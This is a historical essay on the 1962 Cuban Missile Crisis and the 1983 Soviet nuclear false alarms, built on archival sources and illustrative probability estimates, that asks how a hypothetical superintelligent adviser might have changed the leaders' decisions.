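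Marshal Biryuzov flew to Cuba at the end of May, posing as an agricultural engineer called Petrov. He was an artilleryman who knew little about missiles, and he came back convinced that the palms would hide them. Sharaf Rashidov, the delegation's nominal head, agreed. According to *Soviet Deception in the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Mikoyan, who had visited Cuba in 1960, was astonished and thought Biryuzov a fool. General Anatoly Gribkov, one of the planners, believed that only someone without military experience could have reached that conclusion.

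Khrushchev nearly heard another warning in June. Aleksei Dementyev, a Soviet military adviser in Cuba, began to tell him at a meeting in Moscow that nobody could hide the missiles from U-2s. Radchenko and Zubok write that Dementyev stopped when Malinovsky kicked him under the table.

Experts surveyed the sites only after the leadership had approved the plan. The chief of the general staff listed the survey group's members on 4 July, six weeks after the approval (Zakharov 1962, *Composition of Advance Survey Group*). General Igor Statsenko, who commanded the missile division, landed in Havana on 12 July and spent several days looking at the proposed sites from a helicopter. He described his teams' findings in a long report that December. The Russian defence ministry declassified the report in May 2022 along with other papers on the operation. The Wilson Center's *Blundering on the Brink* introduces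 these documents in English.

In the *Report of the Commander of the 51st Missile Division* (1962, Wilson Center Digital Archive), Statsenko reports about fifty palms to the hectare, 12 to 15 metres apart, with crowns three or four metres across. He says they covered a sixteenth of the ground, which matches fifty four-metre crowns covering about 630 of a hectare's 10,000 square metres. With three-metre crowns, the cover would have been about a twenty-eighth. An R-14 missile was about 24 metres long, too long to fit between two neighbouring trees. Each launch area also held tents, fuel trucks, crushed stone and fresh concrete, spread over six to ten square kilometres. The camouflage nets, which matched Russian foliage, showed up clearly against Cuban foliage.

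Statsenko's teams examined 151 areas and found better sites, including level ground with hills 40 to 50 metres high on every side. The general staff rejected the first group of new sites because they were outside the areas named in its own directive, and the second because they lay under an international air route.

Radchenko and Zubok conclude that word of the trees apparently never reached Khrushchev. They blame a system so centralised that staff officers would not question what their superiors had approved. Their account corrects an older explanation by Graham Allison and Philip Zelikow, who thought the missile troops had neglected camouflage because their standard procedures had never required it. Statsenko's men plainly did care about camouflage. However, Statsenko wrote after the crisis, when he had every reason to show that he had foreseen the trouble, and he does not date the tree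 count. The covering letter in Statsenko (1962), in *Letter, General-Major Igor Demyanovich Statsenko, Commander of the 51st Missile Division*, shows that he addressed the report to the commander-in-chief of the missile forces. This was still Biryuzov, the reader best placed to contradict him, which counts in Statsenko's favour. Biryuzov blamed the general staff for excessive centralisation, and he became its chief the following March.

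Khrushchev had no measurement to show whether the missiles would be visible, but a colleague had warned him that they would be. His missile commander, just back from Cuba, told him that they would not. Khrushchev believed the commander, whose answer also allowed the plan to go ahead.

### What Washington could have known

On 19 September the US intelligence agencies issued their agreed view in Special National Intelligence Estimate 85-3-62. They judged that the Soviet build-up in Cuba was mainly meant to protect Castro's government. They wrote that medium-range missiles there would give Moscow a considerable military advantage, but that a submarine base was more likely and either would be "incompatible with Soviet practice to date". According to Statsenko's dates, two ships had already delivered fourteen missiles by then.

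Sherman Kent, who ran the office that drafted the estimate, defended it in a secret article, *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (Kent, 1964). He says an estimate contains plain facts and judgements about two kinds of unknown. Some things are knowable but unknown to us, such as how many Bison bombers the Soviet air force has. Some Soviet official has the exact figure, and better spying might uncover it. Other things nobody knows yet, such as how many bombers of a newer type the Soviets will have in five years. Better spying can't establish that number, because Soviet leaders may not have decided on it, or may decide and then change their minds.

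Kent's defence is fairly strong. The CIA's inspector general later found that, of more than a thousand reports from observers in Cuba over six months, eight could be connected with strategic missiles. Kent thought two or three of those should have made analysts reconsider, but none had arrived by 19 September. Aerial photographs had also repeatedly proved ground observers wrong. Kent argues against always predicting the worst, because policymakers would either stop listening or be frightened into a drastic mistake.

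So the analysts relied on what they knew of Soviet behaviour. Khrushchev had been careful in earlier crises, and they assumed he understood how angry Americans were about Cuba. Kent admits that they "could not believe that Khrushchev could make a mistake". He even argues that Khrushchev's retreat partly vindicated the analysts, because it showed that they had judged the American mood better than Khrushchev had.

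Kent's defence is weaker here because Khrushchev had decided in May to send the missiles, and by September they were in Cuba. Their presence, like the number of Bisons, was knowable, but Washington did not know it. The analysts were still asking whether Khrushchev would take the risk. Kent treats this as a question about how a foreign leader will behave, which nobody can answer with certainty.

The CIA's director, John McCone, disagreed with them. He told a White House group on 10 August that he expected offensive missiles in Cuba, and he repeated the warning to Kennedy later that month. He argued that the Soviets knew they were behind in nuclear missiles, so Khrushchev would try to catch up. *Photo Gap Delayed Discovery* explains that he persuaded few people because colleagues already thought him too hard-line, and he promptly went on to suggest faking an attack on the American base at Guantánamo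 as a pretext for overthrowing Castro. He was right about the missiles, but his listeners could not easily tell his insight from his general suspicion of Moscow.

Smith, writing in the CIA's journal, argues that Kent knew about most of the traps he fell into. Kent insisted on seeing the world through the adversary's eyes, yet his analysts imagined a Soviet leader who understood American opinion and weighed risks as a Western official would. They also missed Khrushchev's reasoning that missiles ready to fire would deter an attack once he announced them. Smith suggests that if the analysts had tested their assumption that Moscow understood American opinion, Washington might have told the Soviets explicitly how it felt about Cuba. He concedes that this might not have changed Khrushchev's mind.

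An adviser in Washington with access only to the files would have had little direct evidence to add. In a November memorandum, the CIA (1962) could find only one early clue to the planning, an intercepted personal message of 11 April to a Russian in Cuba who had worked at a missile test range. But by the end of August the adviser would also have had photographs of new anti-aircraft missile sites, and could have asked what they were there to guard. Suppose it had thought a missile base 5% likely, and judged that the Soviets were three times as likely to build such defences if a base was coming. Odds of 1 to 19 would then become 3 to 19, a probability of about 14%. These figures are illustrative, but they show that even a small chance of a missile base could be an excellent reason to send a reconnaissance plane.

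The investigating adviser would have sent a reconnaissance flight. Arms Control Wonk's *Another Book on the Cuban Missile Crisis* notes that Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, had halted some of these flights to avoid an incident. Storms also hid much of the island for weeks. With persistent flights and a clear day, the Americans might have found the missile sites in late September. This would have given Kennedy more time before the missiles were ready, but they would still have been in Cuba.

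To prevent the deployment, Washington had to act before Khrushchev decided on it. An adviser could have told Kennedy how his remark about Hungary would sound in Moscow and urged him to say early and plainly that he would not accept missiles in Cuba. Kennedy issued such a warning on 4 September, after discussions recorded in Zelikow and May (2001), but by then the first missiles were five days from port. On 8 September the Soviet general staff shortened its deadline for making them ready. Statsenko does not say why, but the dates suggest that the late warning may have led the Soviets to speed up.

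### If Khrushchev had known

An adviser to Khrushchev in May would have had much better information. The Soviet military had shot down a U-2 over its own country in 1960, so it knew the aircraft was a spy plane. Soviet officers were serving in Cuba, and one of them could have counted the palms in a field in an afternoon.

The adviser could then have worked out how long the secret had to last. Statsenko's division needed 48 days from the arrival of the first ship to get all 24 of its R-12 launchers ready. The last R-14s were not due to be ready until 1 January, sixteen weeks after the first landing. If the chance of a plane getting a clear picture of a site was one in five each week, which is a guess, the secret had about a 21% chance of lasting seven weeks (0.8 to the seventh power) and about a 3% chance of lasting sixteen. A lower weekly figure would improve the odds, and the Soviets did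 come close, since the first regiment was ready on 20 October, six days after the U-2 flew over. An honest adviser could have called discovery very likely but not certain.

Given such a forecast, Khrushchev might have ordered better camouflage. The Soviet military reacted that way even after the crisis. Statsenko recommended research into "invisible rays" that could fog the film in a spy plane's camera. Mikoyan, in a speech published by the National Security Archive, mocked the missile troops for leaving their rockets standing as if on parade in Red Square. There were better sites among the hills, and a loyal adviser would have had to point them out if asked. It would also have had to say that hills do not hide a building site from directly above.

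Khrushchev could instead have deployed the missiles openly. Statsenko's report recommends signing a public military agreement with Cuba before readying the first missiles. The Americans had put missiles in Turkey by open agreement, so Khrushchev could have claimed the same right. Raúl Castro, Fidel's brother and defence minister, negotiated a defence treaty in Moscow that summer, but Khrushchev kept it secret because he feared the Americans would intervene before he was ready. His fear was reasonable, since an announcement in June would have given Kennedy the whole summer to block the ships.

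Announcing troops and defensive weapons would have been safer. Washington already knew about many of the weapons and had not acted to remove them, and the September estimate predicted that they would be seen as securing Castro's rule. An adviser could have suggested that Khrushchev use a treaty and a large garrison to protect Cuba and claim a success, though he would have had to give up the quick improvement in the missile balance.

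The best evidence that a warning would have changed nothing comes from Mikoyan. According to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Meeting of the Secretary of the Communist Party of Cuba with Mikoyan* (1962), he told Castro's government on 4 November that Moscow had expected the Americans to find out halfway through, when Soviet troops would already be on the island. He said the Soviets thought the Americans would respond with a blockade, which Moscow could fight through the United Nations and public opinion. If that was true, Khrushchev had already allowed for discovery, and learning that palm trees would not hide the missiles would not have surprised him.

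Mikoyan was speaking to allies who felt betrayed, and he needed the retreat to look like part of a plan. In the same speech he said that secrecy had been "the main condition" and that the military had promised to hide the missiles in the palm forests. The leadership also does not appear to have had a response prepared on the night of 22 October, when it debated into the early hours whether the Americans would invade and whether Soviet troops should then use nuclear weapons. Mikoyan may well have expected the missiles to be discovered, since he had predicted it in May, but it is harder to believe that Khrushchev did.

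Khrushchev also misjudged Kennedy. He boasted to Raúl Castro that Kennedy would do nothing, and he thought it only fair that Americans should live with missiles nearby as he had. If he had been right about Kennedy, the trees would have mattered much less. Kent's distinction applies to Moscow as well, since the palms could have been counted in May, when even Kennedy could not have known what he would do in October. An adviser could only have given odds, based on the Bay of Pigs, the speeches in Congress and the American newspapers. Kent suspected that the Soviet ambassador in Washington, Anatoly Dobrynin, could have given much the same warning from those sources, and that Moscow might have ignored it because it was not secret.

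Khrushchev's conduct once the danger was obvious suggests that he would have listened to both forecasts. On 25 October, three days after Kennedy announced a blockade, he dictated a letter offering to withdraw the missiles in return for a promise not to invade Cuba. When Castro urged him to strike first with nuclear weapons if the Americans invaded, he was appalled. He was willing to take large risks, but he does not seem to have wanted to take this one at its true odds.

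If an adviser Khrushchev trusted had given him both forecasts before 24 May, he would probably have dropped the secret deployment and looked for another way to protect Cuba. Four of the five conditions could have been met at that point. The facts were available, Malinovsky could not have silenced an adviser who spoke to Khrushchev directly, Khrushchev might have trusted an adviser with a good record over Biryuzov, and he could still stop everything with an order. The remaining condition, about preference, is the least certain, because the missile gap would have remained and he might have tried again somewhere else. By August he had fifteen signatures approving the plan, a promise to Castro and ships at sea. Taking the same advice then would have meant admitting a blunder in front of his colleagues, and he would more likely have asked for better camouflage.

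## Kennedy's choices in the Cuban Missile Crisis, 1962

On the morning of 16 October 1962, President John F. Kennedy learned that the Soviet Union was building launch sites for nuclear missiles in Cuba. His intelligence agencies had called this unlikely a month earlier. Until Nikita Khrushchev backed down on 28 October, Kennedy met almost daily with a group of officials that he later named the Executive Committee of the National Security Council, or ExComm. He secretly taped many of the meetings, so we can follow what his advisers told him, when they changed their minds and when he ignored them.

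Kennedy later put the odds of war at "between one out of three and even" (quoted in Saradzhyan, 2021, *Plokhy's New Cuban Missile Crisis Book Offers Glimpse Into the Minds*). If that is roughly right, he ran an enormous risk to remove missiles that he did not think made his country much less safe.

### Why Kennedy would not leave the missiles alone

On the first evening McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, asked how much the missiles changed the balance of power. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, said that the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, thought they changed it substantially, but that he thought they did not change it at all. The transcript edited by Naftali and Zelikow, *Meeting on the Cuban Missile Crisis on 16 October 1962*, shows Kennedy leaning towards McNamara's view, since the Soviets could already blow up the United States. But in September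 Kennedy had publicly warned Moscow against sending such weapons. "Last month I should have said that we don't care," he said. Having given that warning, he thought that doing nothing would increase the danger.

After Kennedy left the room, McNamara called the missiles "primarily a domestic political problem". Kennedy had told the public he would act, so he had to, and congressional elections were three weeks away.

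Kennedy's other reason was Berlin. The western half of the city lay deep inside communist East Germany, and Khrushchev had been threatening for years to force the Western powers out. Kennedy expected him to finish the Cuban bases and then put pressure on West Berlin. If America had just broken its word over Cuba, Khrushchev might doubt its promise to defend the city.

On 19 October General David Shoup, the head of the Marines, pointed out that the Soviet Union had aimed a far larger force at America for months and America had not attacked it. Kennedy agreed that the missiles in Cuba added to the danger without creating it, so an adviser who repeated this would have told him nothing new. In terms of the earlier threshold calculation, Kennedy expected refraining to do great harm, partly to himself and partly to his country. An adviser could have questioned that estimate, for instance by asking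 whether Khrushchev would really risk war over Berlin because of 24 launchers in Cuba. But if voters would not have forgiven Kennedy for breaking his promise, an adviser could hardly have told him that they would.

### From an air strike to a blockade

Kennedy first wanted to bomb the missiles. "We're going to take out these missiles," he said on a tape from 16 October (The Harvard Crimson, 1983). By that evening he was weighing whether to bomb only the missiles, to bomb the aircraft and air defences as well, or to go on to invade. The Chiefs preferred doing nothing to bombing only the missiles, because that would leave Cuban-based aircraft able to hit Florida. Bundy liked the missile-only strike because it punished only the offence that Kennedy had warned about. Kennedy told the planners to be ready by the weekend.

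Robert Kennedy, the attorney general and the president's brother, was among the more warlike that evening. He wondered whether to get the fight over with and accept the losses, and whether to stage an incident as a pretext. In his posthumous memoir, *Thirteen Days* (Kennedy, 1969), he instead recalls listening to the talk of an air strike and telling the president in a note that he now knew how Tojo had felt when planning Pearl Harbor. Sheldon Stern, who has written three books on the tapes, argues on History News Network that the memoir is not a reliable record of the meetings. Robert Kennedy did come to oppose a surprise attack, but later than the book implies.

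McNamara described the alternative on that first evening without yet recommending it. The navy would search ships bound for Cuba and turn back weapons, while aircraft watched the missiles already there. He also kept asking what would follow an attack. He did not know "what kind of a world we live in after we have struck Cuba", and he complained that nobody had thought it through. He wanted a written forecast by the next day. The government lacked that forecast, and forecasting is what a superintelligent adviser would do best.

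By the night of 18 October most of the group favoured a blockade. Kennedy explained why to the Chiefs the next morning, in a meeting transcribed in *The Presidential Recordings* (Naftali and Zelikow, 2001). He said that if he bombed Cuba, Khrushchev would probably seize Berlin. The West could not hold Berlin with conventional forces, so Kennedy would have to fire nuclear weapons, which he called "a hell of an alternative". The Europeans cared about Berlin and not about Cuba, and would blame the Americans for losing the city. A blockade might also lead to trouble in Berlin, but more slowly.

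General Curtis LeMay, the head of the air force, told Kennedy that a blockade would lead straight to war and was "almost as bad as the appeasement at Munich". He expected no Soviet reprisal in Berlin if Kennedy made clear that America would fight for the city. He said the Soviets had backed down in Lebanon in 1958 when America took a strong stand. Kennedy did not believe that the Soviets would do nothing if Americans killed a lot of Russians.

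The agreement on a blockade then broke down. Bundy had wanted to take no action the day before, out of concern for Berlin, but after lying awake that night he favored a surprise air strike. Former Secretary of State Dean Acheson, Treasury Secretary Douglas Dillon, CIA Director John McCone and General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, sided with him on 19 October. George Ball, the second-ranking official at the State Department, was wavering. McNamara now argued firmly for the blockade, and Robert Kennedy said that an attack like Pearl Harbor was not in the American tradition.

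On 20 October McNamara told the president that America would get the Soviet missiles out of Cuba only by offering something in return. He suggested giving up American missiles in Turkey and Italy, and perhaps limiting how long America used the naval base at Guantánamo, according to *Minutes of NSC 505th Meeting* (JFK: The Last Speech, 2026). He also cited an intelligence estimate that Soviet ships would not fight their way through a blockade.

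On 21 October Air Force General Walter Sweeney, who would have commanded the strike, weakened the case for it by telling Kennedy that it would succeed but would probably not destroy all the known missiles (Blanton, *The Cuban Missile Crisis Just Isn't What It Used to Be*). If the bombers had a 90% chance of destroying each of the 24 medium-range launchers, they would have had only an 8% chance of destroying them all (0.9 to the 24th power), and a missile from a single surviving launcher could have destroyed a city. Kennedy announced the blockade on television on 22 October.

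### What Washington did not know

Kennedy's advisers were arguing about an island that they badly misunderstood.

| | Washington's view in October 1962 | What was true | When the public learned it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet troops in Cuba | About 10,000 | About 42,000 | Late 1980s |
| Nuclear warheads | Probably not yet delivered | About 160 | 1992 and after |
| Short-range nuclear weapons | A launcher photographed, no warheads found | About 100 of those warheads | 1992 and after |
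| Nuclear torpedoes near the blockade | Not known | One on each of four submarines | 1995 in Russia, 2002 widely |

Sources differ slightly on the number of warheads. James Blight and janet Lang count 162 in a book excerpted in History News Network's *New book lays out for the first time the full story*, and they say that Soviet technicians made them all ready to fire. The claim about readiness is overstated, because the warheads for the largest missiles never left their ship.

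The short-range weapons matter most for judging the Chiefs' advice. They included cruise missiles, bombs and a small battlefield rocket called the Luna. The Soviets had brought them partly to use against an American landing. When General Gribkov, the Soviet planner, mentioned them at a conference in Havana in 1992, McNamara interrupted the interpreter to make sure he had heard correctly. Blanton adds that documents released later showed more of these weapons than Gribkov had described.

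A nuclear battle was not certain, because Khrushchev had ordered his commanders in Cuba not to use nuclear weapons without instructions from Moscow. But they would have had to obey that order under American bombing and perhaps after losing radio contact.

### The events that neither leader chose

On Saturday 27 October, an American U-2 flying towards the North Pole got lost and strayed over eastern Siberia. Soviet fighters took off to intercept it, and American fighters took off from Alaska to bring it home. Blanton notes that the American fighters carried nuclear-tipped air-to-air missiles. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, told the ExComm about the plane that afternoon, and Kennedy decided to keep quiet unless Moscow publicised it, according to the JFK Library's *Summary Record of the Eighth Meeting of the Executive Committee*. The next day, Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy that the Soviets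 could easily have mistaken the plane for a bomber.

Another U-2 had already been lost over Cuba, where a Soviet missile crew shot it down and killed its pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson. Soviet officers on the island had given the order without asking Moscow, but nobody in the Cabinet Room knew that. *October 27, 1962* (Bundy and Blight, 1987) prints the discussion. Kennedy called the attack an escalation. Alexis Johnson of the State Department said that Cuban gunners might lack discipline, but that a Russian crew firing a missile "is not any accident". Even Llewellyn Thompson, the group's best judge of Khrushchev, thought that Moscow had increased both its demands and the level of violence.

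The Chiefs had already asked for a massive air strike by Monday and an invasion a week later. Several advisers now wanted to destroy the missile battery at dawn. Kennedy first seemed to agree, then chose to send the next reconnaissance flights without fighter escort and see whether anyone fired at them. By nine that evening he had called up 24 squadrons of air reserves. According to the JFK Library's *Summary Record of the Ninth Meeting of the Executive Committee*, he also said he would bomb the anti-aircraft missile sites if the planes came under fire on Sunday and the United Nations had reported back from the Russians.

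McNamara warned that the losses over Cuba would force a full attack, which would almost certainly lead to an invasion. The Soviets would probably then attack the American missiles in Turkey, and NATO would have to hit Soviet ships or bases in the Black Sea. He thought this "damned dangerous" and wanted to disarm the missiles in Turkey before any attack began.

The third event of the day took place near the blockade line, and officials in Washington did not learn how serious it was until decades later. American destroyers had been chasing B-59, a Soviet diesel submarine, and dropping small practice depth charges to make it surface. The charges were harmless, but Vadim Orlov, a signals officer on the submarine, compared the noise to sitting in an oil drum being hit with a sledgehammer. The crew had run down the batteries, could barely stand the heat and had lost contact with Moscow.

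Accounts of what happened next differ. Orlov says that while the submarine was submerged, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, lost his temper, shouted that war might already have started and ordered the crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo. Vasily Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff, was on board and helped persuade him to surface instead.

Two other officers, Anatoly Leonenko and Viktor Mikhailov, said the worst moment came after the submarine surfaced. In their version, which Peace News summarises from Plokhy's *Nuclear Folly*, an American plane fired tracer bullets past the submarine and dropped blinding flares to take photographs. Savitsky thought he was under attack, climbed down and ordered the torpedo readied. The signalman following him got stuck in the conning tower with his searchlight. Arkhipov, still on the bridge, saw a destroyer flashing an apology and called off the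 preparations.

The National Security Archive (2022) published a translation of Arkhipov's only known public account, a talk he gave in 1997. He described searchlights, low-flying planes and more than 300 shells, and said that a captain in that position could have dived by instinct and assumed that war had begun. He did not say that Savitsky had moved to use the nuclear torpedo, and he gave himself no credit. The Archive reads the talk as implicit confirmation that Savitsky had done so, and cites another submarine commander, Ryurik Ketov, who said in 2012 that Savitsky had panicked and that his order never reached the torpedo officer.

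The surface version is now better supported, because Arkhipov's own description of the planes and lights fits it. Peace News argues that both versions could be true, with Savitsky ordering the torpedo readied once under water and again on the surface. But Savitsky left no account, Ketov was on a different submarine, and none of the men who mention the torpedo saw what happened between the two officers on the bridge. The commanders' draft report of December 1962 omits the incident. The witnesses also disagree about whether Savitsky needed Arkhipov's consent to fire. Savitsky probably gave the order, and Arkhipov probably helped to stop him. Nobody can prove the popular story that Arkhipov alone vetoed a nuclear launch, at least until Russia releases its files on the submarines.

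### The secret trade

Meanwhile, Kennedy was arguing with his advisers about Turkey. Khrushchev's private letter, which arrived on 26 October, had asked only for a promise not to invade Cuba. The next morning he publicly asked for the removal of the American Jupiter missiles in Turkey as well. Kennedy pointed out that he had wanted to withdraw the Jupiters the year before because they were militarily useless, and said that to any rational man the exchange would look like "a very fair trade".

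Almost everyone in the room disagreed with Kennedy about the trade. Bundy told him that every official who dealt with the alliance expected NATO to think America was selling out an ally. According to a footnote in *ExComm Meeting of the NSC on the Missile Crisis*, Raymond Hare, the ambassador in Ankara, had cabled that the Turks were proud, disliked compromise and would demand other arms in exchange. Kennedy replied that the allies did not realise that the alternative was war. He said they would reject the trade now and soon wish they had taken it, given "how quickly everybody's courage goes when the blood starts to flow".

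Kennedy was sure that Khrushchev could not retreat from a public demand. Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow, thought Khrushchev mainly needed to be able to say he had saved Cuba, and might still settle for the promise not to invade. Kennedy doubted it, but agreed to accept Khrushchev's first letter and leave Turkey out of the reply. Meanwhile, others were moving towards Kennedy's position on trading the Jupiters. Ball had warned that morning against even raising the matter with the Turks, but by the evening he wanted to trade. So did McCone, and Vice President Lyndon Johnson asked why America should give up the missiles for nothing when it could get something for them.

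Kennedy sent the letter that Thompson favoured, and that evening Robert Kennedy told Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, that the Jupiters would go too, provided that Moscow kept it secret. The administration denied this for years. Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy's speechwriter, admitted in 1989 that he had cut the explicit deal out of *Thirteen Days*, and Dobrynin's cable about the offer became public in 1994. Rusk revealed in 1987 that Kennedy also had a fallback. If the private offer failed, a former UN official would ask the secretary-general to propose the trade publicly, so that Kennedy could accept it as somebody else's idea.

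Khrushchev agreed on 28 October to withdraw the missiles. When he sent a letter that mentioned the Turkish part of the bargain, Robert Kennedy handed it back and said that such a document could ruin his career. The president and his brother were willing to give up the missiles in Turkey only if voters did not find out.

### Three advisers who were not there

If an adviser had known about the short-range nuclear weapons and told Kennedy about them on 22 October, Kennedy would probably still have chosen the blockade, but an invasion would have looked far worse to him. The information would also have counted against a large air strike, since McNamara thought one would almost certainly lead to an invasion.

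The benefit would have come only if Khrushchev had refused to withdraw the missiles on 28 October. If there was a one in four chance of that, an even chance that Kennedy would then have invaded, and an even chance that the defenders would have used nuclear weapons against the invasion, the risk of nuclear use was about 6%. Cutting the chance of an invasion to one in ten would have lowered that risk to about 1%. These numbers are guesses, but they show how advice can make a crisis much safer without changing anything that happened.

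The generals could have drawn the opposite conclusion from the same news. After a reconnaissance pilot photographed a Luna launcher on 25 October, the admiral in charge of the invasion plans asked for battlefield nuclear weapons of his own. LeMay might have argued for striking at once, before the Soviets spread their weapons around the island. Kennedy would still have had to choose between the two conclusions.

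An adviser with only American files could not have counted the warheads, but it could have guessed that they were in Cuba. On 16 October the CIA's deputy director had named a guarded site at Bejucal as the best candidate for a nuclear store. He was right, but the analysts later dismissed the site. The adviser would also have known that America had already put missiles in Turkey. Kennedy seems to have forgotten this on the evening of the 16th, when he said that putting missiles in Cuba was as dangerous as if America suddenly put them in Turkey, and Bundy had to remind him that it had done so.

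The adviser would have helped most by checking routine military operations. If it had read every flight schedule and standing order, it would have noticed that a U-2 flight towards the Pole was planned for the height of the crisis and that fighters in Alaska were armed with nuclear missiles. Kennedy could have cancelled the flight by telephone. He had also worried about the submarines, but McNamara had reassured him that the navy would use only practice charges. The adviser could have pointed out that a practice charge may sound like a real one from inside the hull, as an American captain who had hunted B-59 conceded in 2002 at a conference organised by the National Security Archive. Even without knowing about B-59's nuclear torpedo, it could have warned that the submarine might carry a nuclear weapon and suggested following it without forcing it to surface.

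The third adviser serves both leaders. By 25 October Khrushchev was ready to settle for a promise not to invade. Kennedy was willing to give it, and to withdraw the Jupiters too if he had to. A settlement both would accept therefore existed two days before the worst of the danger, but neither man knew it. Their letters took hours to send and translate, and the demand to withdraw the Jupiters made officials in Washington wonder whether somebody had overruled Khrushchev. An adviser both men trusted could have told them a deal was available and urged them to close it before Saturday the 27th.

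An adviser loyal to both sides would have caused trouble, however. If it had told Khrushchev what Kennedy would concede, Khrushchev would have asked for the removal of the Jupiter missiles from Turkey, and Kennedy would probably have agreed publicly. If it had kept quiet, each man might have suspected it of favouring the other. Good mediators deal with this by saying only that an agreement is possible, and a machine could do the same. But Kennedy would hardly have confided in an adviser that also worked for Moscow. The arrangement would also have left out Castro, whose gunners were firing at American planes on 27 October and whom neither side had consulted about a settlement.

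### Did Kennedy do well by overruling his advisers?

The tapes show Kennedy both rejecting and following advice, so the crisis is only partly a warning against listening to advisers, including artificial ones. Blight and Lang praise him for resisting the many hawks around him, but he began the crisis intending to bomb. McNamara set out the blockade, and Adlai Stevenson, the ambassador to the United Nations, urged him on the first day to explore a peaceful solution before any air strike. Thompson talked him into the reply that Khrushchev accepted. Kennedy overruled the Chiefs throughout, but on most other questions he chose between advisers who disagreed. Bundy and Blight also warn against casting him as a dove among hawks on 27 October, since everyone in the room was looking for a way to avoid attacking Cuba.

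Kennedy's choice was better than bombing mainly because he could correct it. If the blockade failed he could still bomb, but after bombing he could not go back to a blockade. One can object that the advisers he overruled were simply poor, so his success is not evidence about a better one. LeMay's certainty about Berlin did rest on one comparison with Lebanon, and the Air Force could not promise to destroy all the missiles. But his forecast was not clearly worse than Kennedy's, since Khrushchev did back down under pressure and never moved against Berlin. A superintelligent adviser would have seen the advantage of starting with a blockade at least as clearly as Kennedy did, and would probably have recommended much the same course.

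An adviser that is usually right is a greater worry. Kennedy distrusted the Chiefs, partly because of the Bay of Pigs, so he found it easy to ignore them. He would have found it much harder to overrule a machine with a long record of accurate forecasts, even if its files contained nothing about the Soviets' Luna missiles or nuclear torpedoes.

The first three of the five conditions would mostly have held. An adviser could have learned or inferred much of what mattered, and Kennedy asked for opinions widely and changed his mind when he heard good ones. The condition about preference held only in part, because Kennedy badly wanted to avoid war but soon dismissed the option of leaving the missiles in place. So a superintelligent adviser would probably have made the confrontation less dangerous without preventing it.

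Control was the weakest condition. Kennedy could decide not to retaliate for the loss of one plane, but neither he nor Khrushchev could stop a Soviet officer in Cuba from shooting down another. An adviser could have reduced such risks only beforehand, by getting the leaders to cancel flights, call off the submarine hunt and settle sooner. Once Savitsky had ordered his crew to ready the torpedo, only Arkhipov, who was aboard the submarine with him, could give useful advice.

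## The nuclear alarms of autumn 1983

Twice in the autumn of 1983, officers well below the top of the chain of command had to judge whether a nuclear war might be starting. On 26 September, a Soviet satellite system reported American missiles that did not exist. In November, during a NATO exercise, Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland armed their aircraft, and an American general had to advise whether to respond in kind. Reports that the Soviets feared an attack also reached President Ronald Reagan, who was soon looking for ways to reassure them. Information may have done more to change a leader's mind in this case than in 1941 or 1962.

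US-Soviet relations were already very bad. In March Reagan had called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and announced a programme to shoot down missiles in flight. On 1 September a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing 269 people. The United States was about to station new Pershing II missiles in West Germany, close to Soviet territory. Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader, was too ill to appear in public.

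### Petrov's judgement

Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker south of Moscow that received data from Oko, a set of satellites designed to detect the hot exhaust of American missiles. Shortly after midnight, a siren sounded and the system reported a launch from a base in Montana, rating the report's reliability at the highest level. It then reported four more launches.

Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, worked out the probable cause. The system's designers had the satellites view the missile fields at a grazing angle so that the atmosphere would absorb stray light. Near the autumn equinox, however, the satellite, the missile base and the sun lined up, and high clouds could reflect sunlight toward the satellite. Each "launch" was probably a reflection from a different cloud.

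Petrov telephoned headquarters and reported a malfunction. The system had already sent the alarm to the General Staff, according to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018), although popular accounts often say he kept it to himself. He could only tell his superiors whether to believe it.

Petrov's best reason for doubting the alarm was that it reported only five missiles. He had been trained to expect hundreds in an American attack, and he thought nobody would start a war with so few. He also knew the system well, because his main job was tuning its software. In the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), he said that the signal had passed 28 or 29 checks, and that he doubted a real signal could have done so under those conditions.

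Petrov also gave weight to operators who told him they had seen no missiles. The lack of a ground radar detection was weaker evidence than it sounds. The radars could detect a missile only about fifteen minutes before it landed, and a missile from Montana took about thirty minutes to arrive. Petrov decided in under five minutes, according to Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*, so the radars would not yet have detected even a real attack.

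The rest was luck. Petrov said that he was the only officer on his team with a civilian education and that a colleague trained to follow orders would have confirmed the alarm. He put his own chance of being right at about even. The clouds also happened to produce only five reflections. If they had produced two hundred, his best argument, that a real attack would involve many more than five missiles, would have supported the alarm.

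An adviser could have given him much better odds that the alarm was false. Suppose a new warning system produces one serious false alarm a year, and the chance of an American attack in any year is 1 in 100. An alarm is then a hundred times more likely to be false than real. Suppose also that half of false alarms show only a few missiles, but only one real attack in fifty would. Seeing five missiles then multiplies the odds by 25, to 2,500 to 1. These inputs are guesses, but even if the yearly chance of attack were 1 in 10 and one real attack in five showed only a few missiles, the odds would still be 25 to 1 that the alarm was false.

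The adviser might also have found the fault before anyone switched the system on. The Soviet Union knew the satellites' orbits, the position of the sun and the location of the American bases, so an adviser working only from files could have calculated when the three would line up. An adviser able to investigate could have suggested watching the same bases from a second angle, which the Soviets apparently did the following year with a satellite over the Atlantic.

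### What would have happened next

The claim that Petrov saved the world assumes that Moscow would have launched its missiles on a warning alone. Pavel Podvig, who helped to reconstruct the false alarm, disputes this on his website, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2022). At least three higher command centres would have assessed the alarm: those of the early-warning army, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff. Podvig is certain that one of them would have recognised it as false. If none had, the leadership would at most have issued a preliminary command. Korducki explains in *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (2025) that this command only made it possible to transmit a launch order. The order itself would have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.

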